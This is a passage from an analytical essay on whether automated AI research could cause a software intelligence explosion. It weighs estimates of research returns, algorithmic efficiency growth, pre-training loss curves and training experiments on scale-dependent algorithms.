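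Most of these figures are above 1, but that is enough only if labour can do the research alone or if experiments become cheaper as fast as AI labour does. Eth and Davidson assumed an elasticity of 1. At that value, with equal weights on labour and compute and no fall in the cost of experiments, Whitfill and Wu's condition requires returns on total research effort of more than 2, or more than 3 if compute has two-thirds of the weight. A range of 1 to 4 includes values that meet each of these requirements and values that do not.

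The estimates also depend on what counts as research effort. Tadepalli divides efficiency growth of about 2.5-fold a year by growth in research staff of about 2.4-fold a year, which gives returns of 1.07 (0.92 divided by 0.86 in continuously compounded rates). But companies were also increasing their compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If experiment compute grew at that rate and counted equally with labour, returns would be about 0.9. The difference between 1.07 and 0.9 is small compared with the errors in the data, but the first implies accelerating growth and the second slowing growth.

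### Weak links

Some economists think the scarce input could be human work that AI can't do. Research consists of many tasks, and the slowest essential ones limit how fast a project can move. As AI makes the other tasks cheap, these "weak links" take up a growing share of the cost and eventually determine the pace.

Software itself can have bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that runs two processes, only one of which AI helps to improve. If each process uses half the computing power, reducing one's use to zero only doubles overall efficiency. Progress would look explosive for a while and then stall.

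The same reasoning applies outside AI companies. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but might not produce one unless physical production were also automated. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, describe a wider process in which abundant machine intelligence also improves other technologies and production. Extra output can pay for more chips, so compute need not stay fixed. But factories and data centres are slow to build, so this argument supports growth over many years better than an explosion lasting months.

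Tadepalli tests the weak-link argument against data on AI research. In the model, an AI can do some share of research tasks, α, and people do the rest. Even with unlimited AI labour, total research capacity can't exceed:

human researchers / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily one research task can substitute for another. If no task can substitute for another and AI does 90% of them, people can concentrate on the remaining 10%, and capacity rises at most 10-fold. With σ at 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, the limit is about 370-fold, because researchers can shift towards methods that need less human work. Each increase in α raises the limit further, so weak links don't prevent an explosion if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

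An explosion in this model therefore needs two returns above 1. Tadepalli estimates the return on taking over new tasks from time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. Since 2023, the horizon of the leading systems has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work, and attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to software. The resulting return is 3.45.

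The return on efficiency, meaning how few resources AI needs for the tasks it has already taken over, is the 1.07 calculated above. This return was the lower of the two in 80% of 200,000 simulations with randomly chosen inputs. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli cautions that this isn't the probability of an explosion.

This is a reasonable reply to the weak-link argument, but it assumes that task length is what makes research hard to automate. METR's tasks are well-specified software and research tasks. Choosing a research direction might take a person only an hour and still remain beyond AI for years. The model also omits experiment compute, so the 49% doesn't include the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu were trying to measure.

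### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the claim that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate is extraordinary, and that its supporters haven't provided the evidence it needs. One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. For example, keeping chip density doubling about every two years took about 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s.

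The research equation already allows for this through φ, and the example is weaker evidence against accelerating progress than it seems. Over those four decades, chip density doubled about 20 times while annual research effort doubled about four times, so the returns were about 5 by the measure economists use for software. Ideas became much harder to find, but progress would still have accelerated if each doubling in density had also doubled the number of researchers. However, chips don't do research by themselves, and software may have lower returns.

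Thorstad also argues that large improvements in the inputs to AI bring much smaller improvements in ability. In chess and other fields, exponential growth in computing power has produced roughly linear gains in performance. Vinge worried about the same pattern in 2005. If it holds for intelligence in general, doubling software efficiency won't double any ability that helps with research.

Cunningham and colleagues accept something close to this pattern in their calculations. Each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points on Epoch AI's capability index, so exponential growth in compute raises the score linearly. They reply, in effect, that the score's growth needn't accelerate at first, because the outcome depends on how much each point helps research. With returns to research of about 1, doubling efficiency makes the next doubling about twice as hard. To offset this, the 4.5 points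 must roughly double research productivity, which they translate into a threshold of about a 15% productivity gain per point.

From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, doubling software efficiency raises research productivity by about half, which isn't enough to sustain acceleration. Thorstad's doubt is therefore justified for AI research as they measured it, but the 9% figure is rough and has been rising. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Tom Cunningham write that the evidence for any particular bottleneck isn't overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

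## Measured gains from more computing power and from better software

Tadepalli assumed that software efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year when estimating the returns to research. Other researchers put the rate anywhere from 3-fold to 60-fold. AI companies rarely publish the figures needed to calculate it, so outsiders infer it from the release dates, test scores and estimated training compute of released models.

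### Two ways to measure software progress

The simpler method is to pick a level of ability, find the first model that reached it, and look for later models that reached it with less training compute. If the first model needed 10^25 operations and a model released two years later needed 10^23, the compute required fell 100-fold, or 10-fold a year.

Researchers can also measure software progress by holding training compute fixed and looking at how much ability rises. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b used about the same training compute as the much older GPT-3, but it scores far higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, the researcher Anson Ho calculates that this gap implies software progress of 2- to 5-fold a year.

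The second method fits a statistical model to ability, compute and date. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 models on a common scale of ability, using 1,324 scores from 38 tests. They needed a common scale because a single test stops being informative once the best models score close to 100%. GPT-4 came out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. They then related ability to training compute:

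ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much ability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the software. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA family. Models of the same generation share algorithms and data, so differences in ability should come from compute. The average k was 0.168, so 10 times the compute adds about 0.39 to a model's ability.

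Once k is known, each model's b is whatever compute doesn't explain. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. Matching a year's improvement with compute alone would require multiplying compute by exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The central estimate is therefore that software efficiency grows about 6-fold a year.

Small errors in k change the estimated rate a lot, because k is in the exponent. The LLaMA 2 models give a k of 0.20 and a rate of 4-fold a year, while the LLaMA 3.1 models give 0.12 and 20-fold. Each value of k comes from only four models.

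### The estimates

For some time, the standard figure was 3-fold a year, from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues. It used data from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also arrived at 3-fold in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025).

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, applied the fixed-ability method to models from 2023 to 2025. The compute needed for a given ability fell 16-fold a year by the median across ability levels and about 60-fold by a weighted average, which means it halved every two to three months.

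Anson Ho's own best guess in the February 2026 essay is 10-fold. It is higher than the older figures partly because it includes post-training. Early reasoning models alone brought roughly a 10-fold gain in efficiency on some science and mathematics tests. Ho adds that the guess might change from day to day.

| Source | Yearly gain in software efficiency | Range | What it covers |
|---|---:|---|---|
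| Ho and others, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95%, with updated data) | Pre-training |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3-fold | 2 to 40 (95%) | Mostly pre-training |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 1 to 50 (across model families) | Mostly pre-training |
| Scher | 16- to 60-fold; forecast of 20-fold | 2 to 200 (80%, for the forecast) | Catching up with earlier models |
| Anson Ho, Epoch AI | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) | All training |

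Unlike the others, Scher's rates measure how quickly developers can repeat something that has already been done, often with help from the model that did it first. If a new ability takes 10^26 operations, these rates imply that a follower could match it with 10^24 in a little over one to two years. They are useful for predicting when a small group could afford to reproduce an advance, but less useful for predicting when someone will first make it, which depends on progress at the frontier.

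### Why the estimates differ

The clearest problem is a shortage of data. When Ho and colleagues used the fixed-ability method as a check, the results ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold a year depending on the level of ability, with a median of 10-fold. Some comparisons are even less reliable. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. It is more likely that xAI used a lot of compute to reach that performance first than that software improved 5-fold in a month, a rate that would compound to more than 200 million-fold in a year.

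Later models generally had both more compute and better software, so a regression has trouble separating their effects. When Ho and colleagues regressed ability on compute and release date, they estimated software gains of 20-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 7 to 40. When they estimated k from all the models, instead of from families that share the same software, they got 2.7-fold at the frontier. The second approach probably attributes some of the software improvements to compute.

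Laboratories also differ in the quality of their software. One of Anson Ho's papers assumed that every laboratory's software was equally good at any given time, and Ho reports an objection to this from Parker Whitfill. If the laboratory with the best methods also has the most chips, its AI models will be better for both reasons, but the statistical model will attribute the whole difference to chips and underestimate software progress. If the laboratory with the most chips has poor methods, the statistical model will overestimate software progress. Whitfill's correction could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times slower, which Ho calls "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

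Most leading companies keep their training compute secret, and outsiders know even less about the compute used in post-training. This missing information matters more as post-training grows. If a company doubles a model's training compute by adding a long post-training stage, and outsiders count only the first stage, they will mistake the extra ability for a gain from better software.

Developers may also tune models to do well on popular tests. Scores then rise faster than usefulness, which makes the estimates too high. Anson Ho thinks this calls for only slightly more scepticism, because some of the improvement carries over to other tasks.

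Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, is a larger problem for estimates of catching up. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with about 3% of the training compute. This is a gain of more than 30-fold only if the teacher's compute is left out, and distillation would not have helped anyone build the teacher. Excluding models known to be distilled changed Ho and colleagues' estimate only slightly, from 5-fold to 6-fold. However, companies often don't disclose distillation, so some distilled models probably remained in the sample.

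Finally, the equation assumes that a software improvement saves the same proportion of compute in every training run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes a hypothetical method that makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations 4 times as efficient. As training runs grow, measured efficiency rises from 1.1 to 4 without any new software improvement. Davidson thinks AI companies avoid most of this error by measuring progress every few months, when their runs have hardly grown. The public estimates cover several years, so they are more prone to it. Controlled training experiments can test the effect directly.

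With so many problems, there is little reason to trust the exact figures. Still, it would be surprising if every method overstated progress so much that the true rate was close to zero.

### Software's share of progress

The estimates make less difference to software's share of progress than one might expect. Logarithms divide the growth in effective compute between its two sources:

software's share = ln(software growth) / [ln(software growth) + ln(compute growth)]

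If training compute grows 4-fold a year, as in the earlier illustration, the results are:

| Software growth a year | Growth in effective compute | Software's share | Years to a 1,000-fold gain from software alone |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3-fold | 12-fold | 44% | 6.3 |
| 6-fold | 24-fold | 56% | 3.9 |
| 10-fold | 40-fold | 62% | 3.0 |

The results of Ho and colleagues fit this pattern. Frontier ability rose about 0.55 a year on their scale, with roughly 0.30 of that, or 54%, coming from software. Across Ho's range of 2-fold to 50-fold, software's share would run from 33% to 74%.

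The last column varies much more, from 10 years at 2-fold to less than 2 years at 50-fold. Its figures are also based on the assumption that software would keep improving at the same rate without more compute, which can't be tested using the share.

Suppose two laboratories each improve their software 10-fold a year while their compute grows 4-fold, so software's share is 62% at both. One gets its ideas from theory and needs few experiments. The other finds better methods by trying thousands of variations, and it tries more each year because it has more chips. If neither could get more chips, the first laboratory would carry on much as before, while the second would slow down.

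Whitfill and colleagues base their forecasts on a model that resembles the second laboratory, in which spending on compute also produces better algorithms. Their model therefore rules out an explosion driven by software alone. The model assumes this link between compute and algorithms and doesn't show that it exists in real laboratories, but the assumption is compatible with the historical record, in which compute and software improved together.

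The same uncertainty affects the estimated returns to research. With Tadepalli's figure for growth in research staff, software growth of 6-fold a year would raise the estimate from 1.07 to about 2.1, and 10-fold growth would raise it to about 2.7. That would make accelerating progress look much more likely. But if some of the gains came from larger training runs, researchers contributed less and the true returns are lower. After weighing these considerations, Anson Ho came to think a software intelligence explosion was less likely than before, and put the chance of 100,000-fold software progress in a year at about 15%. This is near the lower end of Davidson's range of 10–40% for a similar gain.

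### Better data

A 10-fold yearly gain in software efficiency is hard to explain by new algorithms alone. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek's software should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. DeepSeek did change parts of the network, including how it activates only some of its parameters for each piece of text, but Anson Ho doubts that these changes come close to a million-fold gain.

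Better data could explain much of the rest. Ho credits the best version of this argument to Beren Millidge, an AI researcher. Developers trained early language models on largely unsorted web pages. They now filter their data heavily, choose the mixture of subjects, and add synthetic text that other models generate for specific tasks. A model trained on better examples needs fewer operations to learn the same thing, so measured software efficiency rises even if the algorithm stays the same.

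Spending on data supports the argument. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. Some of that money buys reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks where models practise and get feedback. Models also became more capable in the year before Ho's essay, though training compute grew little. Better data explains this more easily than algorithms whose benefits appear only in larger training runs.

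The evidence is still indirect. Some researchers tried to exclude synthetic data and distilled models from their studies and still found fast progress. Ho and others tried to separate the sources of progress and attributed most of it to more efficient use of data, but small changes in their method sometimes reversed the result. Ho thinks data quality and larger training runs both matter, but isn't convinced that either explains all of the measured gain.

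If the data explanation is right, "better software" doesn't necessarily mean better ideas. Thousands of paid specialists writing and checking examples are closer to a large organised project than to a lone inventor. Synthetic data also takes compute, because a model has to generate it. But a small group can benefit cheaply from that work if it can train on the finished model's outputs.

### Anthropic's training compute

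In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in models' abilities. Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and that public estimates had typically been too high. These operation counts include post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), which cites a clarification by Anthropic.

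These training runs are surprisingly small. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so a Claude model below 10^26 used less than five times as many some three years later. That is less than 1.7-fold growth a year, compared with 4-fold in the illustration. With 6-fold software progress, software's share would be 77% or more.

The calculation compares two companies, and "most" allows exceptions. A commenter on backslashN's post points out that Anthropic's largest models, including Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic may also train its models more efficiently than its competitors do. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said the company believes this, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

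The disclosure also suggests that some estimates of software progress are too low. Suppose outsiders correctly estimated the compute of a model released two years ago but overestimated that of an equally capable new model by a factor of 4. They would miss a 4-fold saving over two years, or 2-fold a year, so a measured rate of 6-fold a year should have been 12-fold. If they had overestimated the compute of both models by the same factor, the rate would be unaffected.

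Anthropic still needs chips, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Final training runs take only a small part of a company's research compute. For OpenAI, Denain and Wu estimate that they account for about a tenth of research and development spending. A company can therefore use a modest amount of compute to train the model it releases and far more to find out how to train it. McCandlish also called compute an important foundation for research, but he expected AI's growing role in that research to speed up progress even if training runs don't get much larger.

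### The loss curves

Another measure, which requires no tests, is a model's loss during pre-training, when the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct token, averaged over many tokens, so a lower loss means better predictions.

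OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026. He argues that progress in this kind of prediction is key to understanding advances in AI, and proposes it as a shared measure for safety standards. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. At these three losses, the typical probability given to the correct token is 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68–0.70, where the probability would be about 50%.

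Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one bend to the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models. On this line, loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.

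The acceleration may partly reflect how OpenAI measured the loss. The test text was a small sample of OpenAI's own code. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports a concern that OpenAI didn't correct for a change in how its models divide text into tokens, and the philosopher Toby Ord's suspicion that the curve's shape is an artefact. Training on more code could also lower the loss on code more than it improved the model generally. But the newest models are far more capable than their predecessors, so the whole acceleration is unlikely to be an error.

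The long flat stretch before 2026 is just as informative. Loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from a dip for the larger GPT-4.5, even though the later models could do much more. The figures that Kaplan published in reply, some of which appear in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), show how far ability can move without the loss:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---:|---:|
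| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's advantage over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had similar losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so these gains didn't come entirely from software.

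Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much of the improvement happens outside pre-training. Among open reasoning models with the same pre-training loss, ability rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of open models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Roughly half of the progress therefore came from something the loss doesn't measure. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' closed models.

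Anthropic's loss curve runs from Claude 1 to three unreleased models. The latest of these, from November 2026, has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Readers can compare the curve's shape with that of OpenAI's, but not its loss values, because each company measures loss on its own text.

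Both companies plotted loss against time. Raschka would have liked to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute, which would help separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods. On a plot against time, a flat loss could hide rapid software progress if each new model reached the same loss with much less compute, and a sudden fall could come from either a better method or a much larger run.

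## Training experiments on where efficiency gains come from

Researchers can separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs by training new models. They change only one component of a training recipe and compare how much compute each version needs to reach the same loss. Researchers call this an ablation when they remove a component or replace it with its older equivalent.

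A comparison at one training size gives a single figure, such as a 2-fold saving. Repeating it at several sizes shows whether the saving stays the same or grows with compute, as it did for Davidson's hypothetical method. Researchers call an innovation scale-dependent if its benefit grows with compute.

### Rebuilding an old network

In training experiments at MIT, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer with the network it replaced, the long short-term memory network (LSTM). An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward, while a transformer can use all the earlier tokens at once. The models were tiny by current standards, with 1.6 to 29 million parameters for the transformers and 1.6 to 11 million for the LSTMs, and all were trained on the same collection of web text.

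The team first tested the many small changes that developers have made to transformers since 2017, using a model with 3.6 million parameters. A newer activation function, the formula that decides how strongly each unit responds, saved 17%. A newer way of encoding word order gave a 44% gain, and changing the learning rate schedule made less than 5% difference. Papers that introduced a change usually reported a larger gain for it than later papers did.

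These small gains also didn't multiply as expected. Reverting four of the changes one at a time suggested a combined efficiency gain of 3.4-fold. When the team reverted all four at once, producing something like the original 2017 transformer, the difference was only 1.3-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T. Changing one part at a time tends to exaggerate what each part contributes, so rebuilding the whole old recipe is safer.

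The modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at about 10^15 FLOP of training compute, and 26 times as efficient at about 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The gap between the modern transformer and the 2017-style one hardly changed with training size.

The reason is that the two networks improve at different rates as compute grows. For each of them, the team fitted the equation

loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

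where C is training compute, A is a constant and 1.9 is the loss that even a perfect model would have on this text. In a 2026 revision of the paper, α is 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.39, so each tenfold increase in compute makes it about 2.4 times as large.

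### From 26-fold to 20,000-fold

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which they took as the frontier in 2025. The 26-fold advantage grows 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute, so it reaches roughly 10,000-fold at that scale. They then multiplied by 2 to account for mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token, and arrived at a total gain of 21,400-fold over the LSTM.

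Two changes account for 91% of that total on a logarithmic scale. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 846, and a correction to how developers divided extra compute between model size and training text contributed a factor of almost 10. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, then working with OpenAI, and several colleagues published advice under which a developer with ten times the compute would make the model about 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as much text. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that model size and training text should grow in about equal proportion. The MIT team calculated the gain from this correction using the Chinchilla formula and did not train any models to check it.

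The extrapolation is the weakest part of the work. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho points out that the training runs ended at about 10^18 FLOP, so the curves extend five orders of magnitude beyond the data. The LSTM runs stopped below 10^17, so their curves extend more than six. The slopes might change over that range, and nobody has trained an LSTM at that scale to check.

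Small errors in the slopes also change the estimate greatly. The original paper put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 6,930-fold, and the revision puts it at 3,360-fold. If the difference between the two values of α were 25% larger or smaller, a change of less than 0.007, the revised figure could be anything from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. That calculation keeps the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, where there are measurements. Without that constraint, the range is 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold.

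An LSTM might also do better with more careful tuning. The team found that turning off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but very little time on LSTMs, which may explain some of the gap between them.

The evidence that the gap widens with compute is much stronger than the evidence for its size at the frontier. The team measured the widening directly between 10^15 and 3 × 10^16 FLOP, and an earlier study of speech models by other researchers also found that transformers gain more from extra compute than LSTMs do. Cunningham and colleagues think this conclusively shows that past progress favoured large training runs. That seems too strong a conclusion from experiments this small, but past progress probably did favour large runs.

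It also creates a problem for any single rate of software progress. If a company stopped inventing things and trained the same mixture-of-experts transformer on more compute each year, its software would appear to become 63% more efficient every year compared with an LSTM. It wouldn't improve compared with an ordinary transformer, under the team's assumption of a constant 2-fold gain.

### What the experiments leave out

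*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, tests the effect of better data, which the MIT team didn't. It combined each of seven yearly model recipes with each of seven yearly collections of training text, from 2019 to 2025. In the largest runs, which used 10^19 FLOP, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better model recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient. The first recipe, GPT-2, was already a transformer, so the modest gain from model recipes fits the MIT finding that later changes to the transformer added little at small sizes.

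The two figures might be different at the frontier. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Many changes to models since GPT-2 were also meant to keep large runs from failing, for example when the training signal becomes unstable or the chips run out of memory. A test at 10^19 FLOP measures almost none of this benefit, because small runs rarely fail in those ways.

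Mixture of experts may be undervalued for a similar reason. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that estimated a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that estimated a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. The studies disagree about the size of the gain, but both found that it kept growing with compute. The MIT team assumed a constant 2-fold gain, which is probably too low for large runs.

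### Whether large discoveries need large experiments

An innovation can improve efficiency mainly in large training runs and still be easy to discover in small ones. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab), examines both where innovations help and where they can be discovered. It estimates the gains from seven well-known innovations using published results, then tests five of them on copies of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. In the table, a value of 1 means no change in efficiency, and a value below 1 means the innovation wasted compute.

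| Change | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million |
|---|---:|---:|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The team classed the first two as dependent on compute, because they were harmful in the smaller model and almost neutral in the larger one. It classed the other three as independent of compute, but their combined gain fell by nearly half when the model roughly doubled in size, when it should have stayed about the same. The gain listed for sparse attention at the larger size is also hard to reconcile with the team's method. It should have been above 1, because sparse attention ended with a lower loss than the unmodified model, 3.418 against 3.542. Two neighbouring sizes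 and a fixed 50,000 training steps aren't enough to establish how any of these changes behaves at the frontier.

The largest efficiency gains in the study come from published results. The original transformer matched or beat the best earlier translation system with about a twentieth of the training compute, and the team estimated the transformer's overall gain at 20- to 50-fold. The team estimated the gain from mixture of experts at 7- to 11-fold but couldn't test it because its models were too small.

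*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a newsletter essay by a member of the team, concludes that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Josephson attributes "perhaps ~99%" of the cumulative gains to innovations that depend on compute. Multiplying the team's estimates together and dividing up the combined gain on a logarithmic scale, as the MIT team did, gives a share of 86% to 89%, and a few innovations account for most of the gains under either method.

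There is better evidence that these innovations produce gains in large runs than that researchers need large runs to find them. Sanderson and colleagues note that researchers often first identify such innovations in smaller experiments. They also cite earlier work in which LSTMs beat transformers at small sizes, but the MIT team found a 6-fold advantage for transformers at 10^15 FLOP, which a gaming graphics card could perform in about ten seconds. If the MIT result is right, the advantage of the transformer, the most valuable innovation of the past decade, would have been visible in a very small experiment.

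Other innovations could be harder to detect in small experiments. Suppose a new method gives a 4-fold gain at 10^25 FLOP and its advantage grows with compute as fast as the transformer's did. At 10^22 FLOP the gain would be about 0.27, so the method would need nearly four times as much compute as the old one. A researcher who tested it only at that scale would reject it. Testing at 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP as well would show the disadvantage shrinking, and the researcher might then predict the crossover, if the trend held.

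Davidson had argued that researchers could extrapolate in this way, and that progress hadn't slowed as near-frontier experiments became scarcer. Josephson replies that "small" experiments at leading companies have become large. An experiment on dozens or hundreds of modern AI chips may be enough to reveal an innovation that an outside group would miss. This is plausible, and it means a company doesn't need a full-size run for every idea.

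### Software progress with fixed hardware

If most gains come from scale-dependent innovations, software progress should slow when compute stops growing. Existing innovations would stop becoming more valuable, and researchers would find fewer new ones if they could no longer run larger experiments. Cunningham and colleagues model the extreme case with an equation in which better algorithms raise ability only if the training run is large enough to use them. In that case, automated researchers could greatly improve algorithms, but most of the benefit would come only once more chips were available.

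Forethought estimates the size of the slowdown from the MIT team's original figures. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as training runs grew. If runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, it would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months instead of every 7, so progress would have been roughly half as fast. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to transformers.

This doesn't mean that a software intelligence explosion would be half as fast as people thought, because it would begin with compute fixed at the size of the latest frontier runs, not at 10^18 FLOP. Transformers would still provide the benefits they already provide at that size, and the value of a new method would depend on how much it helped there. There may also be more useful methods to find at frontier size than in small models, which Forethought notes could raise the expected rate of progress. Researchers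 have also had good reason to look for methods suited to ever larger runs, and they would probably look for different ones if they knew that runs would stop growing.

Gundlach and colleagues infer from this finding that algorithmic progress has helped developers with large models more than those with small ones. A group with little compute can copy the transformer but gets only a fraction of its advantage. Secrecy may not protect methods like this for long, because an advantage that grows with scale becomes easy to notice. In Forethought's example, a badly built transformer in 2026 might beat an LSTM 100-fold instead of 1,000-fold, and nobody would overlook a 100-fold gain.

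### Davidson's reply

In November 2026, Davidson accepted that scale-dependent innovations make an explosion less likely, but argued that the effect is probably small. His reason is that it depends on how a company measures its progress. He gives an example with invented numbers:

1. In 2025 a company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP. In 2026 it trains a better one with new methods and 3 × 10^25 FLOP.
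2. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3-fold.
3. The company then trains a smaller model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP. The 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match it, so the gain with compute held fixed is 2.5-fold.

The usual calculation therefore overstates the gain by a third. This error is far smaller than the one from comparing a new model with an LSTM, because the baseline is only a year old. If methods and compute both improved steadily in Davidson's example, quarterly measurements would reduce the overstatement of the year's gain to about 7%, because each new method would get credit for only one quarter's growth in compute before becoming part of the baseline.

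Even a modest error could matter, however, because some estimates of the returns to research are close to 1. On a logarithmic scale, correcting 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold removes about 24% of the measured progress. The same correction would lower Tadepalli's estimate from 1.07 to about 0.8, which implies slowing progress, while the central estimate of 1.89 for language models would stay above 1.4. With quarterly measurements, Tadepalli's estimate would fall to about 0.99.

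Davidson is also guessing how companies calculate their figures, and his argument is only about how to measure innovations that companies have already found. Automated researchers might still struggle to find new ones if each could run only small experiments, a concern that Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) raises.

Companies could settle the measurement question by publishing the figures in Davidson's example, which show how the previous year's methods perform as compute increases and how the new methods perform with the previous year's compute. In the example, this takes one extra training run using a third as much compute as the new model. The data would be valuable because Tadepalli attributes 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model to the rate of efficiency progress, more than to any other input.

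### An experiment that would separate the views

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that experiments are now the best way to get better evidence. A useful experiment would train each of the best complete recipes from, say, 2022, 2024 and 2026, including their data, at 10^20, 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The researchers would have to tune every recipe equally well at every size, or they would repeat the possible mistake with the LSTM. If the 2026 recipe were 10 times as efficient as the 2022 recipe at all three sizes, past software progress would not have depended much on larger training runs. If it were twice as efficient at the smallest size and 50 times as efficient at the largest, much of the measured progress would have come from growth in compute.

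That comparison would not show whether researchers can find such methods with little compute. A second stage could give several teams, human or AI, a set of unfamiliar methods and enough compute to test them only up to 10^21 FLOP. Each team would predict which methods would work best at 10^24 FLOP, and the organisers would then train models with every method at that scale. Accurate predictions would support Davidson's view that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If the teams repeatedly rejected the methods that turned out to work best, Josephson's worry about discovery would be justified.

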